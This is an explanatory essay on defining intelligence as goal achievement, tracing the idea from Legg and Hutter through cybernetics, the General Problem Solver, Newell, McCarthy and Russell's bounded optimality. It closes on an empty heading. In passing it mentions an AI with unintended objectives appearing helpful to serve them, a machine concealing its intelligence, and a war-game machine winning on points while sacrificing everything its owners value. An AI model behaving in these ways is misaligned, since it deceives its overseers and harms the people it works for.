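# Definitions of intelligence as goal achievement and their role in the concept of AGI

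## Intelligence, goals and agents: the basic terms

Psychologists and artificial intelligence researchers have no agreed definition of intelligence, but many in both fields tie it to success in reaching goals. The best-known definition of this kind for machines comes from the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter in *Universal Intelligence* (2007): "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They also expressed it as a mathematical formula. Under such goal-achievement definitions, a system is intelligent to the degree that it can reach goals, usually across many environments.

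Legg and Hutter arrived at their definition by comparing ten definitions of human intelligence, most of them by individual psychologists. David Wechsler, whose IQ tests became the standard ones, described an ability to act purposefully and deal effectively with the environment. Robert Sternberg described skill in achieving whatever a person wants to attain in life. Legg and Hutter saw in these definitions a common picture of an individual who interacts with surroundings it does not fully know and does well or badly there according to some objective. Their *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (2007) lists some seventy definitions, and several by AI researchers also define intelligence in terms of goals. John McCarthy, one of the founders of the field, called it the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world. Other definitions in the collection don't mention goals,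 such as the psychologist Lewis Terman's, which describes intelligence as the ability to carry on abstract thinking. Legg and Hutter regard capacities such as abstract thinking as causes of intelligence, so a machine that reached its goals through capacities no human has would also count as intelligent.

Defining intelligence as the ability to achieve goals leaves unclear whether an intelligent machine must want something. The word "goals" suggests that it must, but "ability" suggests only that the machine could bring something about if someone gave it the task. The distinction matters because arguments that advanced AI is dangerous often begin from a goal-achievement definition. If intelligence includes pursuing goals, a more intelligent machine is by definition better at pursuing them, which immediately raises the worry about what its goals are. If intelligence is only ability, the argument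 needs a further premise about whether the machine will use its ability, and to what end. Definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for machines with abilities as broad as a human's, differ on the same point.

Legg and Hutter briefly acknowledged that an agent might be intelligent in an abstract sense without having any objective, or any desire to affect its environment. They set this possibility aside because nobody could observe such intelligence and it would have no practical consequence. On that reasoning, their definition includes a goal largely to make intelligence observable.

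### The agent–environment loop

Legg and Hutter took their framework from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards. An agent is a system that receives observations and chooses actions, and its environment is everything it interacts with. In each cycle, the environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, which is a number that indicates how good the agent's present situation is. The agent then responds with an action.

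They illustrate this with a guessing game. Someone tosses two 50-cent coins, and before the coins settle a player guesses whether they will show no heads, one head or two. A correct guess wins both coins and a wrong guess wins nothing. The player is the agent, the guess is the action, the observation is how the coins land, and the reward is a dollar or nothing. With fair coins, one head comes up half the time and each of the other results a quarter of the time. A player who always guesses one head therefore earns 50 cents a round on average, and no strategy does better. If each coin instead lands heads four times in five, two heads come up in 64 per cent of tosses and one head in 32 per cent. A player who keeps count will eventually notice this and switch to guessing two heads, even without being told that the coins are biased.

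In this framework, an agent is any rule that takes the history so far and yields the next action. It need not have beliefs, desires or plans. Legg and Hutter's examples include a person pushing buttons and an algorithm that outputs the digits of a square root. The environment issues the reward and so fixes the task. Legg and Hutter chose this arrangement because an agent with one built-in goal would be too inflexible, while an agent that had to receive its goal in words would need language, which even intelligent dogs lack. They conceded that a more accurate picture would have a third component, a separate goal system that interprets the state of the world and issues the reward, but they included it in the environment for convenience.

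### Three senses of "goal"

The word "goal" can mean an outcome that a system itself pursues, an outcome that a user or designer sets for it, or a standard by which an observer scores it. When a trainer uses treats to teach a dog to roll over, the dog's goal, as far as anyone can tell, is the treat, while the trainer's goal is for the dog to roll over. A judge at a show may then score the dog on speed, which neither the dog nor the trainer had in mind. The third sense requires the least of the system, because an observer can score something that has no goals of its own. For example, one can rate rivers by how directly they reach the sea without implying that they are trying to get there.

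Definitions of an agent differ over whether it must have goals and whose goals they are. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) compares seven definitions from computer science. Franklin and Graesser (1997) described an autonomous agent as acting in pursuit of "its own agenda". Wooldridge (1999) described agents as acting to meet their "design objectives", which someone else sets. Russell and Norvig's 1995 textbook required only that an agent perceive its environment through sensors and act on it through effectors, and did not mention goals.

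Reward in the Legg–Hutter loop is primarily a scoring standard. Legg and Hutter describe the agent's goal as maximising reward, which suggests that the agent pursues it. Yet their example of an agent that performs well in the coin game is a rule that outputs "one head" in every round, whatever has happened before. No player outscores this rule when the coins are fair, even though it does not respond to reward. It does badly when the coins are heavily biased, so requiring success in a wide range of environments reveals the weakness of such rules. It is harder to say whether a high score across many environments is evidence that an agent is pursuing a goal.

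Observers can also make the opposite mistake and see a goal in behaviour that has none. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) illustrates this with a mouse that has no way of reaching some cheese. If an agent counts as pursuing a goal whenever it does as well at that goal as it possibly could, the mouse counts as pursuing the cheese even when it wanders at random, because nothing else it could do would work better. Under this definition, every agent pursues every goal whose outcome it cannot influence.

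### Ability, goal pursuit and autonomy

Ability is what a system could do if it tried or if someone directed it. Goal pursuit is a system's disposition to use its abilities towards some outcome. Goal-directedness is the degree of that disposition, treated as measurable. Autonomy is how far a system acts without human direction, including whether it sets its own goals.

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block used the terms "capacity" and "disposition" to distinguish an ability from its use. Roughly, a disposition is a set of facts of the form "given this input, the system produces that output". A capacity is a set of facts of the form "given this input and suitable internal states, the system produces that output", where the internal states include the right motivation and working output organs. Someone who feigns stupidity, or who is paralysed by curare, has no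 disposition to answer questions sensibly but keeps the capacity. Block added that an intelligent machine might show no sign of intelligence because its programming led it to believe that acting intelligently was against its interest.

An agent's ability can vary while its goal and independence stay the same. Suppose two copies of a chess program play each other, one of them on a much faster computer. Both aim for checkmate and neither takes advice during the game, but the copy on the faster computer searches further ahead and wins.

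There is experimental evidence that goal pursuit can vary while ability stays the same. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025) gave language models simulated blocks of unknown height and a measuring action with random error, which the models could repeat without limit. Most models estimated a block's height reasonably well when that was their only task. They did much worse when the estimate was one step towards building a tower, often because they took too few measurements. Everitt and colleagues interpreted this as a failure to use an ability that the models had demonstrated.

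A system's autonomy can change while its ability stays the same. A programmer might require her approval for each change a coding system makes on Monday, then let the same system run overnight on Tuesday. A system with little ability can also be highly autonomous, such as a thermostat that may run for years with nobody attending to it.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel define autonomy as the capacity to act without external direction or control. They grade it in six levels, adapted from those for self-driving cars, which range from a system that can act only as its principal (the person or group it acts for) dictates to one that performs all tasks without oversight. They distinguish autonomy from generality, efficacy and goal complexity. Efficacy is the ability to perceive and change the environment, so a program that executes trades has more of it than one that only recommends them, even if both are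 equally good at picking shares. Goal complexity ranges from pursuing a single direct aim to generating new goals. Since generating goals belongs to this scale, a system could reach the highest level of autonomy while working only on goals that other people gave it. Everyday talk of "autonomous AI" tends not to distinguish between who supervises a system's steps and who chose its goals.

Autonomy can be separated from efficacy, generality and goal complexity in practice. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), an experimental study, varies the AI's autonomy between scenarios while holding the other three constant. The term "autonomy" also has an older usage. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026), a survey, quotes Russell and Norvig as saying that an agent lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's prior knowledge rather than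 its own perception and learning. By that measure, a chess program whose makers wrote in all its chess knowledge has little autonomy, even if no one intervenes during a game.

### Definition and test

A definition of intelligence states what it is, whereas a test is a way to find evidence of it. The psychologist Edwin Boring merged the two in 1923 when he wrote that intelligence is what intelligence tests measure. Block objects that defining intelligence by a test makes the test infallible by definition. His example is the Turing Test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. It is sensible to ask whether a machine that passed is really intelligent, or whether one that failed did so for an irrelevant reason, but both questions would be absurd if intelligence meant passing the test. Joseph Weizenbaum wrote a program of about two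 hundred lines that imitated a psychiatrist just by picking key words out of the user's sentences, yet his secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private.

Legg and Hutter make the same point with an analogy from mathematics. An infinite sequence of digits is random, roughly speaking, when it has no significant regularity. Nobody can check for every possible regularity, so people run a finite number of statistical tests. If randomness were defined as passing those tests, someone could construct a perfectly regular sequence that counted as random. Legg and Hutter argue that it is better to define the concept in its strongest form and accept that tests only approximate it. Their own measure of intelligence is a definition in this sense. No computer can calculate its exact value, and a practical test could only estimate it from a finite sample of environments.

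The difference matters for goals because tests measure performance, which depends on effort as well as ability. Cyril Burt, another psychologist in Legg and Hutter's collection, wrote that in measuring a child's intelligence "we try to rule out" the effects of zeal, interest and industry. This can fail, since a bored child and a slow one may give the same answers. Testing animals is further complicated, as Legg and Hutter acknowledge, because the tester can convey the task only through rewards. An animal may therefore fail because it could not solve the problem or because it never learned what the problem was. Good results can also mislead. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) points out that an AI system with objectives its makers did not intend may still appear competent and helpful, because helpful behaviour serves those objectives.

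### Four test cases

Four cases help to tell the definitions apart, and every definition in the sections that follow has to face them.

The first is a program that only plays chess, such as IBM's Deep Blue. Legg and Hutter remark that if the rules changed, Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while Deep Blue would be useless until engineers reworked it.

Block argued against judging intelligence by behaviour alone, using a thought experiment about a gigantic look-up table, an idea McCarthy had mentioned in passing in 1956. Programmers record every sensible typed conversation of up to an hour, and the machine finds a recording that matches the conversation so far and prints the next line. Block says this machine has "the intelligence of a toaster". Legg and Hutter, by contrast, do not care how a machine works as long as it performs well.

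Another kind of system only answers people's questions. Its answers may draw on a great deal of knowledge, but they change the world only through the people who read them.

The last is an able person who does not care to try. She could solve everything on a problem sheet but hands it in blank.

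## Purpose as feedback in cybernetics

The idea of recognising a mind by how it reaches its goals is older than computing. In *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), William James called the pursuit of ends, with a choice of means, "the mark and criterion of the presence of mentality". He compared iron filings drawn to a magnet with Romeo drawn to Juliet. The filings press forever against a card covering the magnet's poles and never pass around its edge, but Romeo climbs a wall built between him and Juliet or finds another way round. He keeps the same end and can change his path indefinitely, whereas the filings follow a fixed path and reach the magnet only if nothing happens to block it.

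James knew that a useful result can come about blindly, as in digestion or the growth of plants. Physiologists of his time therefore altered an animal's body to see whether it still produced the same result. When they put acid on a headless frog's right knee, the frog wiped it off with its right foot. When they amputated that foot, the frog often used the left one. Pflüger and Lewes argued that a mere trigger mechanism would only have waved the stump, which did sometimes happen. James reported their argument without endorsing it, but he adopted the principle behind it. In his own explanation, an intelligent agent has an idea of an end it has not yet reached, and this idea helps determine what it does.

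### The classification of 1943

Cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, kept the fixed end and the varying means but tried to do without the idea of the end. Its founding text grew out of war work. As Pickering recounts in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow had been trying to build a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. They then developed a general classification of behaviour with the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth. *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) proposed studying any object, living or not, only through its inputs and outputs, leaving aside its internal structure. The paper counted any change of an object with respect to its surroundings as behaviour, then divided behaviour step by step.

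"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" first separates active behaviour, in which the object itself supplies the energy of its output, from passive behaviour, in which it does not. A thrown stone is passive, and so is a soaring bird, which only controls energy that stays outside it. The iron filings in William James's example, which are drawn to a magnet, would presumably be passive too.

Rosenblueth and colleagues called active behaviour purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed to a goal, meaning a final condition in which the object reaches a definite correlation, in time or space, with another object or event. A clock is active but not purposeful. Its maker had a purpose, and its movement is orderly, but it does not work towards any particular final condition. A gun likewise serves its user's purpose without having one of its own, but they regarded a torpedo with a target-seeking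 mechanism as intrinsically purposeful.

Rosenblueth and colleagues further divided purposeful behaviour by whether signals from the goal modify the action while it is under way. A snake strikes at a frog too fast to correct its movement by sight, so its behaviour is purposeful but has no feedback. A homing torpedo uses feedback because it keeps correcting its course with signals from the target. They reserved the word "teleological" for purposeful behaviour with feedback. Philosophers had distrusted teleology because it seemed to require a future event to cause a present one. Feedback does not require this, since the signals that steer a torpedo arrive before it turns.

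The last division concerns prediction. An amoeba follows the source to which it reacts without predicting where the source will go. A cat chasing a mouse runs towards where the mouse will be, which Rosenblueth and colleagues called first-order prediction. Throwing a stone at a moving target requires second-order prediction, because the thrower must foresee the paths of both the stone and the target. A torpedo that steers towards a ship's present position is non-predictive, like the amoeba, while one that aims ahead of the ship uses first-order prediction, like the cat.

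Under the 1943 paper's classification, whether something counts as purposeful can depend on where the observer draws its boundary. The paper does not discuss thermostats, but a thermostat and its furnace together are active, purposeful, guided by feedback and non-predictive. The wall switch alone is passive, like the soaring bird, because it only controls energy that comes from elsewhere. It therefore does not count as purposeful, since only active objects can.

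### How negative feedback works

In negative feedback, the gap between a system's present state and its goal controls its behaviour in a way that closes the gap. Engineers used negative feedback long before anyone described it as purpose. *The Engineering of Purpose*, a history of such devices, begins with a water clock in Alexandria in the third century BC and goes on to James Watt's governor of 1788. When a steam engine ran too fast, the governor's two spinning balls flew outwards, which reduced the flow of steam.

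Suppose a thermostat set to 20 degrees heats or cools a room once a minute by half the remaining error. Starting from 16 degrees, the room goes to 18, then 19, then 19.5. If someone opens a window and the temperature drops to 17, the next correction is 1.5 degrees. The thermostat does not need to detect the open window, because it responds only to the error.

Whether the room settles depends on the size of the correction. If the device corrects by one and a half times the error, the room goes from 16 to 22, then 19, then 20.5, overshooting by less each time. If it corrects by two and a half times the error, the room goes from 16 to 26, then 11, then 33.5, and the swings keep growing. If the correction is *k* times the error, each new error is (1 − *k*) times the last, so the room settles only when *k* is between 0 and 2. A negative *k* would be positive feedback, and the device would cool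 a cold room.

Rosenblueth and colleagues saw the same growing swings in patients with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain involved in movement. These patients look normal at rest, but when one carries a glass of water to his mouth, his hand swings more and more widely until the water spills. They suggested that the cerebellum's main function is to control the feedback in purposeful movement. In *Cybernetics*, Wiener (1948) paired this "purpose tremor" with the opposite fault, in which a person who gets no feedback about his hand's position cannot pick up a pencil. The comparison showed that treating purpose as feedback could suggest an explanation of a medical condition, which merely calling behaviour purposeful could not have done. It did not prove that purpose is feedback.

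### Taylor's objections

The philosopher Richard Taylor attacked this account, and Rosenblueth and Wiener complained in *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior* (1950) that he seemed to object to almost everything in their paper. His two objections that matter most for definitions of intelligence are that the account makes nearly everything purposeful and that it cannot handle goals that do not exist.

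Taylor (1950), in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, noted that by the 1943 definition a static object exhibits "behavior" if the things around it move. He was right about the wording, but the objection is minor. Rosenblueth and colleagues had themselves called the definition too broad to be useful unless narrowed by adjectives such as "active," which does not apply to a static object.

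Taylor's objection to the term "correlation" is stronger. He pointed out that it was undefined and took it to mean only that two things stand in some mutual relationship. On that reading, a clock whose spring happens to run down at midnight on New Year's Eve would count as purposeful, because it is active and reaches a final condition correlated in time with another event. The clock can't be excluded on the grounds that no signal from midnight guided it, because Rosenblueth and colleagues also allowed purposeful behaviour without feedback. One of their examples was a machine set to hit a lamp although it is insensitive to light. Only the intention of the person who set it seems to distinguish that machine from the clock. Taylor doubted more generally that anyone could identify the goal of an inanimate process without tacitly bringing in human purposes.

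Dropping the branch without feedback would meet part of the objection, but later attempts to define goal-directedness by self-correction ran into similar trouble. Bedau's *Goal-directed systems and the good* reviews the account of the philosopher Ernest Nagel, who required that a system can reach its goal by different routes and recover from being deflected. A marble in a bowl meets both conditions, and so does a pendulum, which comes to rest at the bottom of its arc after every gust of wind. One repair is to require at least two independent forces that restore the goal state, as when the kidneys and muscles together regulate the water in a mammal's blood. But gravity and magnetism both restore a steel pendulum with a magnet beneath it, and nobody thinks the magnet gives it a goal. Nagel also proposed that the balance between disturbance and correction must come from the system's own structure,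 since a steam engine stops regulating its speed once someone disconnects the governor. Bedau replies that the marble's behaviour also depends on the structure of its system, since it stops returning to the centre if someone shatters the bowl.

The 1943 classification, unlike this later version, would exclude the marble and the pendulum as passive. But a candle flame supplies its own energy and regains its height after a draught, so it can't be excluded on the same grounds. Taylor therefore has the stronger argument on whether the account is too broad, at least against any version that claims to separate purposeful things from everything else.

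The objection about absent goals is that people look for things that are not there, whereas the 1943 account describes a goal as a relation to some other object or event and requires signals from the goal at some time. An alchemist can spend his life seeking the philosopher's stone without ever receiving a signal from it. James's version avoids this problem because the alchemist can have an idea of the stone whether or not it exists. Taylor's own account also relied on desire and belief.

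In their reply, Rosenblueth and Wiener described a car that follows a man along a road to run him down. They asked what important difference it would make to the analysis of the car's behaviour if mechanical sense organs and controls guided it instead of a human driver. On this point they are more persuasive than Taylor. People know their own purposes without watching themselves, but they judge other people's largely by what those people do. Anyone who accepts the car's pursuit of the man as evidence of the driver's purpose needs a reason to reject the same evidence when there is no driver.

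The example does not help with absent goals, however, because the man is there on the road. A thermostat is a better example. In a freezing house with the windows open, the room may never reach 20 degrees, but the device still works towards that temperature because the setting is inside it. A goal can therefore be a condition that would stop the corrections if it were met, and no actual object has to match it. This lets the feedback account cover absent goals, but it conflicts with the account's method, because Rosenblueth and colleagues wanted to leave out internal structure, which includes the setting. To infer the setting from outside, an observer would have to vary the conditions and see which changes the device counteracts, as the physiologists did with the frog.

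"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (1943) does not rely wholly on outward behaviour. It admits that the phrase "may be interpreted" is vague, and defends the concept of purpose by appealing to voluntary action. Someone who decides to drink selects the purpose and not the particular muscle contractions, and the paper treats this as a physiological fact rather than an interpretation. For machines, though, it relies only on the observer's reading of input and output, which leaves open how to choose between rival readings. One observer may say that a torpedo seeks ships and another that it seeks engine noise, and on an ordinary run both predict the same course. Modern tests for attributing goals to AI systems face the same ambiguity.

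### Ashby and appropriate selection

A thermostat corrects errors in a fixed way, so if someone wires it backwards, it will keep making a cold room colder. The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby built a machine, the homeostat, that could change how it corrected errors. Asaro's *An historical essay on cybernetics* describes the 1947 homeostat as four interconnected units that together resisted outside disturbances. Each unit had a movable magnet whose position was affected by currents from all four units. The connections stayed the same as long as the magnets stayed near the centre. When a magnet moved too far, a switch in its unit stepped through new, arbitrary settings until the whole arrangement became stable.

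The same principle would fix the badly adjusted thermostat. Suppose its makers allow a range of 10 to 30 degrees, and the device picks a new value of *k* whenever the room leaves that range. With *k* at 2.5, the third correction takes the room to 33.5 degrees, so the device switches to another value, perhaps a worse one, and keeps switching until it reaches a value between 0 and 2. It needs no theory of heating. In James's terms, it varies its means far more than an ordinary thermostat does, and it could even recover from faulty wiring. Ashby's machine therefore meets much of the test that physiologists had applied to the frog, although few people would want to say it has a mind.

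Ashby later connected this kind of search with intelligence. In *Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier* (1956), he argued that solving a problem means selecting appropriately from a range of possibilities. A chess player selects a move, and a mathematician selects a proof from among the possible strings of symbols. What people call intellectual power may then be the power of appropriate selection. If so, a machine could amplify it, much as an engine amplifies muscle power. People would specify what counts as an acceptable result, and the machine would search for a way to get it, even on problems its designers could not solve.

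This makes intelligence a matter of degree, unlike purpose in the 1943 sense. Rosenblueth and colleagues did have one scale of ability, the order of prediction, and they guessed that a rat or a dog could not manage the third or fourth order whereas humans might go much higher. But predicting its target's path makes a torpedo more accurate without making it more purposeful.

Neither scale measures breadth. The requirement that one system succeed at many different goals came from elsewhere. A program that only plays chess is purposeful on the 1943 account because it works towards checkmate and adjusts to its opponent's replies. It may also select moves superbly, and its inability to do anything else does not count against it. A system that only answers questions would also do well by Ashby's standard if it answered correctly. The gigantic look-up table would select sensible replies too, although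 its programmers did all the selecting in advance, and a method that ignores internal structure cannot take that into account. The able person who hands in a blank sheet selects nothing, so an observer who goes by behaviour would find neither purpose nor intelligence. Asaro writes that the homeostat's model of goal-directed search became central in artificial intelligence, where programs for means–ends analysis compared a present state with a goal and looked for steps to reduce the difference.

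### Wiener's warning

If people specify the goal and the machine selects the means, a badly specified goal becomes more dangerous as the machine gets better at selecting. Wiener drew this conclusion in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). He was concerned with machines that act so fast and irrevocably that people cannot step in before the action is complete. Anyone who uses such a machine, he wrote, had better be quite sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". The argument depends on speed, because the owner of a slow machine is part of the feedback loop and can switch it off on seeing it go wrong.

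Wiener's warning applies even to a machine that is not conscious, has no desires of its own and is good at only one thing. Taylor's objections to attributing purposes to machines do not affect it, because people supplied the purpose in question. Wiener's example was a machine that learns to conduct war by playing war games. If the rules for scoring a victory differ from what a country wants, he wrote, the machine may win on points while sacrificing everything the country cares about, including its survival.

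## Intelligence as reaching goals in early artificial intelligence

A thermostat stores its goal as a setting and responds only to the size of its error. The problem-solving programs of the 1950s stored a description of the desired state, compared it with a description of the present state, and identified the kind of difference between them. They could also make removing a difference a new goal, which a simple feedback device cannot do.

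### Means–ends analysis

Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon developed the General Problem Solver (GPS) in 1957. In "A General Problem-Solving Program for a Computer" (*Computers and Automation*, 1959), they illustrated its main method, means–ends analysis, with a parent who wants to take a child to nursery school. The difference between the parent's situation and the goal is distance, and a car changes distance. The car won't start because it needs a new battery. A repair shop has batteries, but the parent has to tell the shop that one is needed, and so looks for a telephone. A device that acted only to reduce its distance from the school would never pick up a telephone, because doing so doesn't bring the child any nearer.

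GPS works with objects and operators. An operator turns one object into another, as a saw turns logs into boards. In chess, the objects are positions and the operators are legal moves. In logic, the objects are formulas and the operators are rules for rewriting them. The programmers supplied a list of the differences that can hold between two objects, ranked by importance, and a table showing which operators affect which differences.

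To transform one object into another, GPS finds the most important difference between them and creates the subgoal of reducing it. It then looks in the table for an operator that affects this difference and creates the subgoal of applying it. If the object does not yet fit the operator, GPS creates another subgoal of transforming the object so that it fits, and applies the same procedure to that subgoal.

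In one example, GPS had to turn the formula "R and (if not-P then Q)" into "(Q or P) and R", where the letters stand for any statements. It took three rewriting steps:

| Present formula | Difference from the target | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| R and (if not-P then Q) | R is on the wrong side | Swap the two sides of an "and" or an "or" |
| (if not-P then Q) and R | "If–then" stands where the target has "or" | Rewrite "if A then B" as "not-A or B" |
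| (P or Q) and R | P and Q are in the wrong order | Swap the two sides of an "and" or an "or" |
| (Q or P) and R | None | |

At the second step, GPS first found another rule that changes connectives, but the formula did not fit it. Making it fit would have required changing the connective, a subgoal GPS rejected as no easier than the one it already had. GPS then moved on to the next rule. The whole solution used sixteen goals and subgoals.

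The same methods, with different operators and a slightly shorter list of differences, proved that (tan *x* + cot *x*) sin *x* cos *x* = 1, using 33 goals. Newell, Shaw and Simon called the program general because its problem-solving methods were separate from its facts about any subject. *A Guide to the General Problem-Solver Program GPS-2-2* (Newell, 1963) documents a later version, whose core took up about 4,700 words of computer memory. Logic needed another 2,100, and a puzzle about ferrying missionaries and cannibals across a river needed 900.

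This generality had limits. *Problems with GPS*, a page of course notes from the University of Texas at Austin, points out that the difference between the present state and the goal may be a poor guide to action. A chess player who compares the opening position with checkmate learns little about which move to make. The *Computers and Automation* paper acknowledged that no chess or checkers program of the time made essential use of subgoals.

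Newell wrote in his guide that goals describe "the situations GPS wishes to obtain". A separate part of the software, called the Experimenter, gave GPS its problems, so the user chose the main goal and GPS created only the subgoals. The computer scientist Drew McDermott complained in 1976 that artificial intelligence researchers gave their programs flattering names and then believed them, and GPS was one of his examples. His warning applies to "wishes", but the word "goal" had more basis, because the target formula determined which difference GPS found and therefore which operator it tried.

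Like a thermostat's setting, GPS's stored target need not match anything that exists, and GPS can work towards a formula that its rules can never produce. Anyone who can read GPS's memory can find its target without guessing it from behaviour, whereas two people watching a torpedo may disagree about whether it seeks ships or engine noise. Newell, Shaw and Simon (1958) explained behaviour by a program that generates it, and Newell and Simon (1975), in *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, stressed that researchers can look inside a program.

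### General intelligent action

In that lecture, published in 1976, Newell and Simon measured a system's intelligence by its "ability to achieve stated ends" despite the variations and difficulties of its task environment. They noted that narrow tasks obscure this ability, because programmers can foresee everything that might vary. They required "general intelligent action" to be as broad in scope as human action. In any real situation, the system must be able to behave in ways that suit its ends and adapt to the demands of the environment, within some limits of speed and complexity.

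Both formulations describe an ability, but they differ in whose ends count. "Stated ends" could come from a user, whereas "the ends of the system" suggests that the system has ends of its own. The difference hardly matters for GPS, which worked towards whatever end it received, but it does matter for a person, whose own ends may conflict with the ones an examiner states.

Newell and Simon proposed that a physical symbol system, roughly a machine that stores and manipulates symbols, has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action. They offered this as an empirical hypothesis about how machines achieve intelligent behaviour, which evidence could overturn. It is separate from their account of what intelligent behaviour is, so one can reject the hypothesis and keep the account.

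They also explained why achieving a goal takes intelligence. They defined stating a problem as specifying a test for solutions and a way to generate candidates. Chess has a simple test, checkmate, but nobody has a generator that produces only winning moves. Trying every sequence of moves quickly becomes impractical, because 30 legal moves at each turn give 27,000 sequences of three moves and 729 million of six. They set aside imaginary machines that could search an exponentially growing tree of possibilities without slowing down, and concluded that for a system with limited resources, intelligence consists in "making wise choices of what to do next".

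### The knowledge level

One can describe a computer as circuits or, at a higher level, as a program that manipulates symbols. Newell (1980) added a level above the program in *The Knowledge Level*, an address he published as a paper in 1982. At this level, a system has only knowledge, goals and possible actions, and under a principle of rationality it uses its knowledge to choose actions that attain its goals. If a chess program's goal is to win and it knows that a certain move gives checkmate, an observer can predict the move without reading the program's code. Newell regarded the knowledge level as a real feature of systems, whereas the cyberneticists of 1943 had asked only whether an observer "may" interpret behaviour as purposeful.

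Real systems fit this description imperfectly. If knowledge includes everything that follows from what a system knows, a chess program that knows the rules already knows the best move in every position, yet no program plays that well. Dietterich's *A Knowledge Level Analysis of Learning Programs* used the knowledge level to separate two kinds of learning. Learning changes a program's knowledge-level description if the program acquires new knowledge, but not if it only becomes more efficient.

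In *Unified Theories of Cognition* (1990), Newell used the gap between real systems and this ideal as a measure of intelligence. By this measure, a system is intelligent to the degree that it uses everything it knows to pursue its goals. If a driver takes the long way round because she has never heard of a short cut, her ignorance doesn't count against her intelligence. Taking the long way would count against it if she knew the short cut and wanted to save time, because she would then have failed to use her knowledge.

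By Newell's measure, a system that knows almost nothing can be perfectly intelligent. For example, a thermostat that knows only the temperature and acts on it uses all its knowledge. A definition of general intelligence must therefore also require breadth. *Towards the Knowledge Level in Soar* describes one way to do this, which is to list the capabilities that general intelligence seems to require. The paper is about Soar, a later system that Newell built with John Laird and Paul Rosenbloom.

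Newell's measure is also close to what Everitt and colleagues later called goal-directedness. They attributed the language models' careless measuring in the tower task to weak pursuit of a goal. Under Newell's 1990 definition, the same carelessness would count as a lack of intelligence, provided the tower really was the models' goal, because a more intelligent system in his sense is one that pursues its goals more fully.

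### McCarthy, Albus and Fogel

McCarthy called intelligence "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world" to separate it from the other things that help people succeed. If a boulder blocks a road, one traveller might roll it aside by strength, another might pay a passing crew to move it, and a third might work out where to place a branch as a lever. All three achieve the goal. McCarthy's definition excludes muscles, money and the branch itself, but includes working out where to put the branch. To compare the travellers' intelligence, one would have to give them the same body, money and tools and see who still succeeded.

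Because a calculator computes, whether it adds to a person's intelligence under McCarthy's definition depends on whether the system being judged is the person alone or the person with the calculator. Someone who knows the combination of a safe can open it without working anything out, and the phrase "computational part" does not settle whether that knowledge counts as intelligence. Newell's measure settles this because it takes knowledge as given and rates how well the system uses it. McCarthy's definition requires very little about goals, since a system could have the ability to achieve goals before anyone gave it one.

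James Albus, an engineer who worked on robots, tied intelligence more closely to a goal the system has. His 1991 "Outline for a Theory of Intelligence", as quoted by Legg and Hutter, defines intelligence as a system's ability to act appropriately in an uncertain environment. An action is appropriate if it raises the probability of success, so an action that succeeds only by luck does not count. Success means achieving subgoals that support the system's "ultimate goal".

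In the same paper, Albus wrote that designers and operators, rather than the systems themselves, set the ultimate goals of machines. He wrote that natural selection sets those of living things, whose ultimate goal is to propagate their genes. By that standard, a brilliant mathematician who decides against having children might score badly, which is a reason to doubt that a biological function can stand in for a person's own goals.

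In 1995, David Fogel defined a system as intelligent if it generates adaptive behaviour to meet goals "in a range of environments". His definition does not mention an ultimate goal. Its wording is close to Legg and Hutter's, but they treat intelligence as a matter of degree, while Fogel's definition only classifies systems as intelligent or not. Applying it therefore requires deciding how different environments must be to count as a range. A thermostat, for example, meets its goal in both cottages and office blocks, but few people would consider those different enough.

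### Rational agents and limited computers

Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig built their 1995 textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, around the rational agent. Given what it has perceived so far and its built-in knowledge, an ideal rational agent always takes the action with the highest expected score on a performance measure. An action can be rational even if it turns out badly, as in their example of a man who sees no traffic, starts to cross the street and is killed by a door that falls off a passing airliner.

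In the textbook, outside observers set the performance measure. A vacuum-cleaning agent, for example, might be measured by the amount of dirt it picks up in one shift. The agent does not need to contain a description of this measure. The simplest agents in the book link a perception directly to an action, such as braking when the car in front brakes. Such an agent is rational wherever no other rule would do better. Other agents store a goal and search for ways to reach it. For Russell and Norvig, giving an agent a goal is one technique for making it score well.

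Working out the best action takes time, but the definition of the ideal rational agent ignores this. Several definitions in Legg and Hutter's collection allow for this limit. Ray Kurzweil defined intelligence as the ability to use limited resources, including time, optimally to achieve goals. Russell made the idea precise as bounded optimality, partly in work with Devika Subramanian. He judged the agent's program, rather than each action, by whether it was the best one for its machine. Let *M* be a machine, *E* the environments it will face and *U* the performance measure, and let *V*(*p*) be the expected score under *U* of program *p* when it runs on *M* in *E*. A program is bounded optimal if no other program that *M* can run has a higher *V*.

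Suppose a parcel passes a sorting machine every second. Program A needs three seconds per parcel and never makes a mistake, while program B needs half a second and is right nine times in ten. A can handle only one parcel in three, so it sorts about 33 out of a hundred correctly. B sorts about 90 correctly, so it is the better program despite its mistakes. On a computer six times as fast, A needs only half a second per parcel and sorts all hundred correctly, which makes it better than B.

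Bounded optimality takes the hardware as given, as Newell's measure takes the knowledge as given and McCarthy's definition sets aside the body and its tools. Because *U* is again a standard set outside the program, a bounded-optimal program might be a list of reflexes that contains no goal. Russell later criticised the assumption that designers can specify this standard correctly.

### Turing, Minsky and Brooks

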